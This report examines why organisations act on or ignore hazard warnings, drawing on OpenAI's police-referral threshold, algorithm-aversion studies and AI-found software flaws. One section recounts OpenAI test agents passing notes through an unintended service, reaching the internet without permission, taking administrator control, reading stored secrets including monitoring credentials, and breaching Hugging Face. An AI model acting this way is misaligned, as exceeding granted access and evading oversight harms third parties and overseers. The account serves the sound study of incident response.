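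| Accounts as alarming as this one | Referrals that would be false alarms | Highest worthwhile cost of each referral |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | $400,000 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | $40,000 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | $4,000 |
| 100,000 | 99.999% | $400 |

If 1,000 accounts worried reviewers as much as this one did, OpenAI should have referred them all unless the typical referral did serious damage. If 100,000 did, its caution looks reasonable, because even a short visit by two officers could cost more than $400. This count excludes accounts that the software flags but reviewers can clear quickly, which may be most of those flagged. A debate among a dozen employees suggests that the case stood out, but a service with hundreds of millions of users could produce many such cases.

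OpenAI's threshold for calling the police is likely to be higher than the one that would best serve the public. The victims, their families and the town bear the $40 million loss unless a court makes the company pay, while the company itself loses out if it angers users by passing their conversations to the police.

### The alerts before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's employees disagreed about what the Tumbler Ridge flag meant. In the second case, the staff who investigated an alert confirmed that the problem was real but let the activity continue.

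Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI models that carry out tasks on a computer with little human direction, and the test measured how well they could hack. OpenAI's technical report on the breach, published in August, gave dates for the signs that its staff had seen beforehand.

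The first came around 26 May. An internal team saw an agent exchanging notes with other agents through a shared software service that OpenAI had not meant for that purpose. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not describe any action that followed.

On 27 June a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and found that its agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

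Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use of the service made it unavailable, and on 5 July OpenAI's monitoring systems raised another alert. This time the responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline that day, cancelled the agents' credentials, and spent 5 and 6 July fixing the weaknesses they had found. The company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

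Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised a further alert on 19 July, about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI investigated, connected its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, and shut the test down.

These warnings stopped at different steps. The observation in May seems to have gone no further than the team that made it. The June alert reached people whose job was to respond, and they noticed, investigated and believed it but missed its significance. The July warning reached people who had the power to act and did, but they treated the episode as damage to a piece of software, so they repaired the software and restarted the test that had caused the damage.

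OpenAI's explanation of the July decision supports the organisational view better than anything in the Tumbler Ridge record. The company wrote that the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet its responders had traced the June alert to that message board eight days earlier. That information had not reached the people judging how serious the incident was.

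The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says more bluntly that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were getting out to the internet. This is true only in the sense that one team had seen it. The headline also goes further than OpenAI, which conceded in hindsight that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". That is not a claim that an earlier response would have prevented the breach.

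### Why confirmed alerts did not stop the test

The on-call staff may have had an understandable reason for their advice in June. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so once responders had traced the scanning to the test, it could have seemed like a routine alarm. OpenAI has not said that this was their reasoning. It does say that agents' behaviour can fall between the usual categories of safety incident and security incident, and that recognising it may take several specialist teams. Security staff who see a network scan will ask whether an intruder has got in, but someone who studies how AI models misbehave might have been more troubled that agents in separate test runs were passing notes to each other.

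Unlike the earlier signs, the alert on 5 July came after the service had already broken down. An outage interrupts people's work, so they don't need persuading that something is wrong. In May and June the agents had done no visible damage, so a responder who wanted to halt the test would have had to argue from what the agents might do next. A warning is much less useful if people act on it only once damage is visible. The delay can also weaken the warning system. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents went on to read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

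Stopping a test run is far less disruptive than sending police to a teenager's home, and by 27 June the responders knew that the agents were going where they should not. Under the cost-loss rule, the decision to continue the test is therefore harder to defend than the decision not to call the Canadian police. But the same caution about hindsight applies, because OpenAI has not said how many alerts its responders handled that month, or how many tests they would have halted by stopping every one that behaved oddly.

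### Blaming the organisation for everything

The organisational view can seem to explain every failure, because whenever harm follows an unheeded warning, an investigator can find a person who should have heard it or a manager who should have acted. Both of these cases became public because of the harm, and both come from one company, which deals with unusual hazards at unusual speed. Warnings that a company handles well rarely make the news. OpenAI says that it notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk, but the coverage of Tumbler Ridge does not include a count of these notifications or of any attacks they may have prevented.

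The cases also don't show how organisations would treat a warning that an AI system had reasoned out and written in words. Press reports describe an automated review system in the first case, and OpenAI describes a cybersecurity monitoring tool in the second. Neither is described as a language model, so both may have worked more like the scores and fixed rules that hospitals use. In Tumbler Ridge, the decision-makers weighed their colleagues' arguments as well as the software's flag.

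To do more than explain outcomes afterwards, the organisational view has to predict that the same warning will have different effects depending on who receives it and what authority they have. The hospital trials test this only partly, and their results are mixed. CONCERN appeared to save lives, but sending alerts straight to the response team at Barnes-Jewish Hospital made almost no difference.

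The June alert at OpenAI also went to people whose job was to respond, and they investigated it without stopping the test. The on-call staff may have lacked a rule on how much unauthorised behaviour requires stopping a test, or a way to reach someone who knew what the message board implied. OpenAI says the monitoring it has installed since the breach would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But a human responder had already looked into the agents' behaviour two weeks before the breach, so this alert would have helped only if it had led to a different decision. The company has since begun to define when responders must pause a test and who has the authority to decide.

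## Does it matter that the warning comes from a machine?

The alerts that OpenAI's responders investigated in the summer of 2026 came from monitoring software. The responders might have taken the same message more or less seriously from a colleague. People who dismiss warnings may do so partly because software sent them, while people prone to automation bias may trust a machine over a colleague. If people respond to reliability, the source should stop mattering once they know how often its warnings are right. If the organisation is the obstacle to acting on a warning, a colleague has an advantage mainly because a person can argue the case and keep pressing it.

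Psychologists have run many experiments on whether people weigh advice differently when it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, and have found effects in both directions. People sometimes give the algorithm's advice less weight, which is called algorithm aversion, and sometimes more, which is called algorithm appreciation.

### The same advice under two labels

In the standard experiment, participants make an estimate, receive a piece of advice, and may then revise the estimate. Everyone gets the same advice, but the researchers tell some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Any difference in response must then come from the label. Researchers measure the response as the weight on advice:

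weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then advised them that it was 163 pounds, one pound below the truth, and let them revise their guesses. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30% when they thought it was the average guess of other people. At those rates, someone who first guessed 183 pounds would revise the guess to 174 on the algorithm's advice and to 177 on other people's.

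Participants also preferred the algorithm's advice when they predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 for the algorithm, 0.21 for people) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 and 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a society for the study of judgement and decision-making, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

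A difference of this size could change a decision about a hazard. Suppose an engineer thinks a system has a 2% chance of failing and receives a warning that puts the chance at 42%. The engineer's estimate rises to 20% if the warning comes from an algorithm and gets a weight of 0.45, but only to 14% if it comes from people and gets a weight of 0.30. If shutting the system down is worthwhile above 15%, the engineer will act only on the algorithm's warning. However, an engineer might not treat a warning of failure as people treat a guess about how much a stranger weighs.

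People can prefer a machine's advice to a person's and still give it far less weight than its accuracy warrants. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that an algorithm had derived it from 314 people's estimates. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have given the person's advice a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight of about 1, but they gave them weights of 0.24 and 0.34.

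### After the algorithm makes a mistake

The participants in those experiments had no track record by which to judge the algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested what happens when people see how an algorithm performs. In their first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real past students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Before the paid part, each participant saw the model's accuracy over 15 students, their own accuracy, both, or neither. They then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus.

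The model was more accurate than the participants in all five studies. People made 15% to 29% more error than the model in the student task, and 90% to 97% more when ranking American states by number of airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better, but this group was among the least likely to choose it. Seeing a person's larger mistakes didn't significantly reduce the share who bet on the person.

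These results count against the view that people respond to reliability, because many participants who could compare the two records directly still relied on the forecaster with the worse one. They did respond to the model's errors, but they judged those errors more harshly than a person's. Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. In one of the airline studies, participants who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. They expected to get about 17 right themselves and got about two.

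The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that, before seeing any results, participants in the 2015 studies either preferred the model or were indifferent. People may therefore start out with a favorable view of an algorithm and turn against it when it errs.

A hazard-warning system is unlikely to avoid errors for long. Even if 90% of its warnings are true and the errors fall at random, 65% of users will have received at least one false alarm after ten warnings, and 88% after 20. With a system as unreliable as the early version of Epic's sepsis score, nearly nine in ten users would get a false first alert. So any initial goodwill towards the machine is likely to be gone by the time a rare, serious warning arrives. However, Dietvorst and colleagues studied inaccurate predictions, not false alarms, and people may forgive a false alarm more easily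 if checking it takes only a minute.

### Advice that contradicts one's own judgement

A doctor who overrides an alert is choosing their own judgement over the machine's, which does not show that they distrust machines. The same doctor might also have rejected a pharmacist's objection. To separate distrust of machines from self-confidence, Logg and colleagues repeated one of the airline tasks and varied the alternative to the algorithm. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose to have the algorithm's estimate determine their bonus, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. Dietvorst and colleagues saw a similar pattern when comparing two of their studies, and suggested that aversion to algorithms may be strongest among people whose forecasts the algorithm could replace.

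Logg and colleagues also tested people more like those who receive warnings at work. They compared 70 American national security professionals with 301 online participants, who made forecasts for their jobs less often. Both groups forecast events such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the roughly 30% that is usual in such experiments. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the online participants'.

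If this result applies more widely, whether a warning is labelled as coming from a machine or a person matters least to the people with the most authority to act on it, because they discount advice from anyone. That would produce high override rates even without the fatigue that critics blame for them. But the professionals were a small, self-selected and almost entirely male group, and they differed from the online participants in more than expertise.

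### What the pooled experiments show

Three large meta-analyses published in 2025 pool experiments of this kind and report the average effect as Cohen's *d*. This is the difference between two groups' average responses divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. A negative *d* here means people responded better to a human than to an AI system. If *d* is −0.50, about 69% of people dealing with a human respond more favourably than the average person dealing with an AI system, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

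In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues analysed 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment. When both conditions held, *d* was 0.27, a modest preference for AI. Otherwise it was −0.50, a preference for humans.

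MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people tend to favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection and sorting large datasets. They resist it in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis, where they want someone to recognise their particular circumstances. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people are reluctant to rely on AI to diagnose skin cancer, even though it has proved at least as good as humans.

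The table below gives two further analyses from the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, one that leaves out eight extreme results and one that divides tasks at the median ratings for capability and personal treatment.

| How people see the task | *d* without extreme results | *d* with tasks divided at the median |
|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, personal treatment unnecessary | 0.27 | 0.20 |
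| AI more capable, personal treatment necessary | −0.43 | −0.36 |
| AI less capable, personal treatment necessary | −0.36 | −0.40 |
| AI less capable, personal treatment unnecessary | −0.47 | −0.70 |

### What this predicts for a technical warning

A flaw in a computer program is the same no matter who reads the report, so few people would expect personal treatment from a system that reports one. The prediction then depends on whether the decision-maker thinks AI is better than people at finding flaws. If so, the first row applies, and the warning should be received slightly better than the same warning from a person. If not, the last row applies, where aversion is strongest. The two rows differ by 0.74 or 0.90 standard deviations, depending on the version, so the AI's perceived competence matters more to how a technical warning is received than anything else in the table.

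This would also explain why early mistakes are so damaging. If a few false alarms convince an engineer that the system is worse than a human reviewer, its warnings drop from the first row to the last, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

Some hazard warnings concern a particular person. OpenAI's flag on the Tumbler Ridge account was a judgement about one teenager's intentions, and many people would want a human who understood her circumstances to make that judgement. In such cases, the framework predicts that people will be averse to the software however accurate it is. Sepsis alerts are harder to classify, because people in different roles may see the same task differently. In MIT Sloan's example, a recruiter thinks ranking CVs is impersonal, while the applicants think it is very personal. A doctor might likewise see a sepsis score as an impersonal calculation from blood tests, even if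 the patient would not.

These predictions are rough. Coders, not the participants, rated how capable people think AI is in each context and how much personal treatment the task needs. Results also vary widely within each row. With extreme results excluded, 80% of new studies are expected to fall between −0.14 and 0.67 in the first row and between −1.12 and 0.17 in the last. A new experiment on software warnings could therefore find almost no effect of the source in either row.

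### Experts, stakes and who decides

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants in research on how consumers respond to AI. The average *d* was −0.21, which means that about 58% of people dealing with a human respond more favourably than the average person dealing with AI. New results are expected to fall between −1.20 and 0.78 in 95% of cases, so the average is a poor guide to any one setting.

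The detailed results, posted online as *Descriptive Statistics*, help to explain why Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation. The effect size *d* was −0.27 when the alternative to AI was a human expert and 0.01, essentially no difference, when it was someone without expertise. Most participants in *Algorithm appreciation* compared the algorithm with other members of the public. An AI system that warns of a software flaw or an infection usually competes with a security engineer or a nurse, so the comparison with experts is the relevant one.

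Some of the aversion remains when AI is as good as a human. The effect (*d*) was −0.53 where the AI system performed worse than the human, −0.23 where it performed equally well, and −0.11, too small to distinguish from zero, where it performed better. People therefore respond to competence, which is consistent with the reliability view, but a machine may have to be better than a person to be taken as seriously.

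Aversion was almost absent when AI systems had limited autonomy (*d* = −0.05) but strong when they had extensive autonomy (−0.28). That is encouraging for hazard warnings, since a system that only warns leaves the decision to a person. But aversion was also stronger in legal matters and public safety (−0.45) than in operations and management (−0.12). The public safety figure rests on only 28 effect sizes, and the studies in that category did not necessarily involve warnings.

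The meta-analyses can also contradict each other on narrow subsets of the evidence. Qin and colleagues found that physical robots increased appreciation, while Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion was strongest toward robots, with a *d* of −0.83 from 13 effect sizes.

### Whether aversion is fading

Aversion to AI has weakened in the published experiments. Zehnle and colleagues report an average *d* of −0.42 for studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for those from 2020 onwards. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, similarly found "a small, decreasing reluctance to accept AI" across 287 effect sizes covering more than 119,000 people. The two teams analysed much of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent samples would be.

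Aversion to AI has declined more clearly in people's judgements than in their behaviour. In studies from 2020 onwards, Zehnle and colleagues found no aversion in judgements such as how competent an AI system is (*d* = 0.02), but some remained in behavioural responses (*d* = −0.19). People now seem to regard AI as about as competent as a human but are still somewhat less willing to act on its output.

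A separate meta-analysis on advice found a similar difference between how people rate advice and whether they follow it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* reports that people who only evaluate advice rate AI and human advice about equally, while people who must decide whether to follow it prefer human advice. For example, people rate an AI-generated health plan as highly as a human's but are less likely to adopt it.

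The preference for human advice was weaker when a decision felt remote or had little personal relevance. A hazard warning goes to someone who must decide what to do, so surveys of how much people trust AI warnings probably overstate how many would act on one. A company leader might be more open to an AI system's warning about harm to distant strangers than to one about their own product, though they might also feel less need to act on the warning about strangers.

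Zehnle and colleagues pooled studies published up to 2023, most of them from before the public had much experience with capable language models. These studies cannot show how people treat a warning from a current system. Part of the decline may reflect changes in what researchers chose to study.

### Experiments closer to danger

Most of this evidence concerns consumer choices, hiring, news, investment and forecasts with small prizes. Only 21 of the 440 effect sizes in Zehnle and colleagues' analysis came from field settings, and only 52 from experiments in which participants' rewards depended on their choices. Zehnle and colleagues conclude that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, but neither field settings nor real rewards made a statistically significant difference in their separate comparisons.

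A few experiments in Qin and colleagues' collection come closer to hazard detection. In 2002, Dzindolet and colleagues compared human and automated aids in a visual detection task. Logg and colleagues cite this study as part of the evidence that people turn to human judgement after seeing an algorithm err. In 2007, Madhavan and Wiegmann studied how the source, pedigree and reliability of information affect operators who use a decision aid. A test of hazard warnings most needs to separate the effects of source and reliability. The Dutch experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, described earlier, also varied the source and found no extra deference to the algorithm.

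A direct test would give professionals the same warning of danger with the same evidence, varying whether it was labeled as coming from a colleague or an AI system and how many false alarms that source had raised before. The test would leave out a human messenger's standing and persistence, so finding no effect of the label would not show that a company could replace the colleague with software. A language model can also produce arguments for its warning, but that concerns how persuasive the warning is, not its label.

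### Remedies for aversion

If people discount a warning because a machine produced it, a hospital or company can try to reduce that aversion. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on such remedies. On average, the remedies reduced aversion by 0.23 on a scale equivalent to Cohen's *d*. Changing the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, with a reduction of 0.55. The paper lists telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms, among the most promising approaches for further tests.

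The second approach, describing a task as objective, fits Qin and colleagues' framework because it may reduce the sense that the task needs personal treatment. The first approach, telling people what their colleagues do, could backfire with hazard warnings. A hospital whose doctors override nine in ten alerts would have to tell each new doctor that their colleagues override most alerts.

Giving people some control can also help. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which participants chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. It concludes that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. For a hazard warning, this might mean letting the recipient adjust the severity rating before deciding. But someone who wants to carry on could then lower the rating of a true warning until it no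 longer requires action.

Another possibility is to show people that the system improves. In the 2015 studies, participants thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that convincing people that models can learn might reduce aversion. A team that reported each false alarm to the developers and heard what changed as a result would have a reason to believe that the system was improving.

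Any of these remedies could also increase the use of a system that people are right to ignore. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a survey of 240 firms in which those that used algorithms for forecasting made fewer errors, so persuading more firms to use them would probably have helped. That reasoning holds only if the algorithm forecasts better than people do. If only 12% of a system's alerts are true and each response is costly, a remedy that raises compliance may do more harm than the aversion did.

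## Is an accurate warning enough? Software flaws found by AI

In 2026, AI systems sent thousands of warnings about software flaws to maintainers, the people who look after a program's code. Accuracy has not been enough to get most of these flaws fixed. Outside experts checked several thousand of the findings and judged more than nine in ten of them real, but maintainers have so far fixed only a minority of the flaws reported to them. Research on algorithm aversion gives little reason to expect maintainers to reject a competent machine, because a software flaw doesn't call for personal treatment.

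### From report to patch

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit, for example to read private data or take over a computer. People who find one normally report it privately to the program's maintainers, so that attackers do not learn of it before a fix exists. Much of the world's software is open source, meaning anyone may read, use and change the code. Volunteers or very small teams maintain many of these projects.

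Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, an open-source tool for transferring data over the internet. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), he says that for each report he checks the claim, judges how important it is, writes a patch (a correction to the code), works out when the mistake entered the program, and writes a public advisory explaining the flaw. The project then has to release a new version, and users have to install it. A count of patched flaws may therefore refer to corrections to the code or to corrected versions that users can download, and neither count measures how many users are safe.

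By convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovering the flaw, or about 45 days after a patch appears if the maintainers finish one sooner. Maintainers who do nothing know that attackers will eventually read about the flaw.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, started Project Glasswing. It gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released publicly because hackers could use it to do harm. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it reported in those projects as high or critical, the two most serious grades. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real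 and 1,094 (62.4%) as both real and serious.

Few of the medical alerts described earlier are nearly that accurate. Yet Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches, so they clearly believed at least some of the reports.

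Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the 90-day windows had not yet closed. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so the company's count probably missed some patches. And the people receiving the reports already had too much to do.

Later figures make it possible to test the first reason. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the company's totals for 22 May, covering flaws of every grade: 1,596 reported and 97 patched, or 6%. By 2 November, the public dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) tracks its reports showed 5,087 reported across 680 projects and 629 patched, or 12%. All the windows for the May reports had closed by then. Even if every one of the 629 patches had gone to a flaw reported by 22 May, about 60% of those 1,596 flaws would have stayed open for more than five months. Anthropic has since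 found that many of its reports duplicated one another, so the true share left open may be a little lower, but the window explains only a small part of the shortfall.

Uncounted patches could explain the rest only if they were very common. If maintainers had fixed half of the flaws reported by November, Anthropic would have missed three patches for every one it counted.

The remaining explanation is overload. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, or 71%. A reply may be only a note of thanks, but the large drop in numbers comes between replying to a report and fixing the flaw.

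By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates, a term that covers every crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. About seven in eight had not gone to any maintainer. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376, and Anthropic calls this human checking the rate-limiting step.

### Disputed counts

Anthropic sells the models whose findings it counts, so outside reviews of its records are useful. The most critical comes from VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities and so has its own commercial interest. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined the ledger that Anthropic publishes beside its dashboard, which has an entry for each finding. In September he counted 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones among 2,736 entries, while the dashboard listed 421 as patched. The gap had widened by November, when Garrity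 found 217 fixed in the ledger and the dashboard listed 629, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

The two records agree on almost everything except the number of patches. Garrity's November counts add up to 5,083 findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, four fewer than on the dashboard. The difference in patches may be due to timing. Anthropic names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure window closes, so the ledger may still list a recently patched flaw as reported. Anthropic has not given this explanation itself, so for now 217 patches is a safe minimum and 629 is the company's own estimate.

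Garrity also divides the number of fixes by the number of candidates, which gives less than 1%. This is a fair criticism of how Anthropic publicised its findings, but a poor measure of whether people heed warnings, because maintainers cannot act on reports they have not received.

He takes the number of withdrawn findings as a reason to doubt Anthropic's accuracy figure. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) gives other possible reasons for a withdrawal. The flaw may already have been known, or someone may have edited the entry, which creates a new one in its place. So the 245 withdrawals can't all be counted as false alarms.

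Anthropic's definition of accuracy is a better reason for doubt. Its accuracy rate was 94.2% in November, but Anthropic counts a finding as true if the bug is real, even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely ever to fix it. A maintainer gains nothing from reading either kind of report. By November, Anthropic had also marked 1,654 ledger entries as duplicates of its other findings. It lowered its totals because it had already sent many of them out, so some maintainers must have read about the same flaw twice.

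The accuracy of Claude's severity ratings is harder to settle. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of the outside firms, which gave the same rating in 88% of 1,868 cases. But the firms agreed with only 170 (56%) of Claude's 302 critical ratings, and lowered most of the rest to high.

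Anthropic explains that maintainers often have rules for their own project that the model cannot see. This is plausible because a flaw that looks dangerous in isolation may sit in code that attackers can hardly reach. Whatever the reason, if nine in ten reports are labelled high or critical, the label does little to help a maintainer with a long queue choose which to fix first.

### curl before and after the reports improved

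Maintainers had reason to distrust AI reports before 2026. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) cites an estimate by Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week. By March some projects were getting hundreds at once, often from people who could not answer questions about them.

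curl had paid rewards for reports of real flaws for six years. By 2025, according to *AI's hidden tax on open source maintainers* (2026), a fifth of the submissions were AI-generated, and most of those turned out to be false or worthless after hours of checking. Stenberg ended the rewards in January 2026. The project also left HackerOne, a website through which companies and projects receive such reports, but returned in February, as Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) notes in a correction.

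In the spring Stenberg's complaint changed. He said the quality of the reports was "way higher than ever before" and that he was spending almost all his days on them. He wrote that if he did not keep pace, the backlog would grow and weigh on his mind.

curl did act on the better reports. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) describes a release that fixed 18 flaws, a record for the project, after Mythos Preview's discovery of a single bug had set off a wider search. All 18 were of medium or low severity. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, then announced 22 fixes for 14 October, a few weeks ahead of schedule, because one report had described a much more serious flaw. Stenberg and his colleagues were responding to how much harm the report warned of, as the cost-loss rule recommends, and not only to how often such reports were true.

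The curl project also found a way to spend less effort on minor flaws. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) explains that from 26 October the project wants flaws of low or medium severity reported publicly, like ordinary bugs. It will still handle serious ones privately.

Better reports were not always accurate by curl's standards. In June Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, wrote that an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits had spent a week on curl's code, presumably with OpenAI's models. The engineer listed 22 issues, and the project was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability. In late October curl joined OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that leaves the project to check the findings. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, dates its first automated email to 5 November. A day later, according to Infosecurity Magazine, he said Anthropic had sent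 him 45 reports. He had analysed 34, of which 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity.

This is far below 94%, partly because the outside firms had not checked these reports first, and probably also because curl is an unusually well-examined program. The standards differ too. A firm will confirm a bug if it can reproduce the crash, while Stenberg has to decide whether anyone could use the bug to attack curl's users. The firms' figure can predict how a maintainer will respond only if the firms judge reports by the same standard as the maintainer.

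### Recipients who own the code

Companies that look for flaws in their own programs have fixed larger numbers of them. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses used a generally available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these businesses fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who must also coordinate the disclosure. Companies with paid engineers can patch on a large scale. NSFOCUS, a security company, counted 622 fixes in Microsoft's July 2026 update, though it did not separate the flaws that AI had found.

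These totals do not give a response rate, because Anthropic does not report how many flaws the same businesses found and left alone. The businesses had also gone looking for flaws, while many open-source maintainers received reports they had not requested. A business that ignores a flaw in its own product may suffer the loss itself, whereas a volunteer maintainer loses little because the harm falls on strangers who use the code. The contrast with open source therefore reflects incentives as well as staffing.

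Help Net Security's *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings they haven't* (2026) reports on a survey of security teams about their backlogs by ProjectDiscovery, which makes security-testing tools. Nearly half of the teams in organisations with at least 5,000 employees said they close or postpone findings without fully checking them because they lack time. Of the teams that skip full checks, 57% said that at least three in four of the findings they do check are real.

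These teams are dismissing warnings that they expect to be mostly true. The findings they don't check may be less reliable than the ones they do, since a sensible team would start with the most convincing. But nearly nine in ten of the teams that do this worry that their backlog contains real flaws. More than half of the security leaders in the survey admitted to the practice, compared with about a third of the staff who do the checking.

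Half of all respondents said hiring more people would not solve the problem. One reason may be that findings come from many sources. Teams with five or more sources were nearly twice as likely as those with one or two to close findings without a full check. Several tools may report the same flaw in different words, and somebody has to recognise the duplicates.

### Reports that arrive with a fix

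If maintainers lack time, the sender could do more of the work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a test in which GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, and its owner Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects. According to the Taiwanese press account *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each remaining flaw by hand and worked out a remedy. This took about two days per project. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws.

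A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program in the test, said it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report before starting a fix. Reports with a tested fix were much quicker to handle. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library, said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended on maintainers' limited time.

Trail of Bits also writes patches itself. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), which launched the effort, reports that maintainers had already merged 37 of them into their code. Trail of Bits has since reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 projects. Maintainers have merged fixes for 466 of them, and another 213 finished fixes are still waiting. The company lists no fix for the other 1,357, though its total includes reports closed after a first check.

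| Reports | What the sender provided | Sent | Known fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, serious flaws, to 22 May | Checked report for most; some unchecked | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Anthropic, all flaws, to 2 November | Checked report for 37%; the rest unchecked | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Trail of Bits | Report, sometimes with a patch | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| Wolf and Cochran, to 15 November | Checked report with a remedy | 99 | 55 | 56% |

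The last row needs some caution because the six projects all receive money from a GitHub security fund and were probably better prepared than most. They had also agreed to take part, and the sample is small. Only 14 of the 55 fixes had reached an official release by 15 November. Anthropic defines a patched flaw in one place as one with a released fix and in another as one whose patch has been merged into the code. If the stricter definition applies, the comparable figure for the GitHub test is 14 of 99, which is no better than Anthropic's results, although more releases may have been on their way.

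GitHub's own researchers make the strongest claim for this approach, saying that maintainers fix 95% of the flaws they report to them. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026), Peter Stöckli says a person checks every report, includes a demonstration of the flaw, answers questions and helps test the fix. He does not say how many reports the figure covers. A team that reports only the flaws it has time to support will have a high rate partly because it sends fewer reports.

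### Trust, capacity or cost

A simple model shows how much accuracy can achieve when time is short. Suppose that maintainers have *H* hours a month, that checking a report takes *c* hours, that fixing a real flaw takes *f* hours, and that a share *v* of reports is real. If there are always more reports waiting, then:

flaws fixed per month = (*H* × *v*) / (*c* + *v* × *f*)

The table assumes 40 hours a month and 45 minutes to check each report, the middle of the ImageMagick maintainer's range. The fixing times are illustrative.

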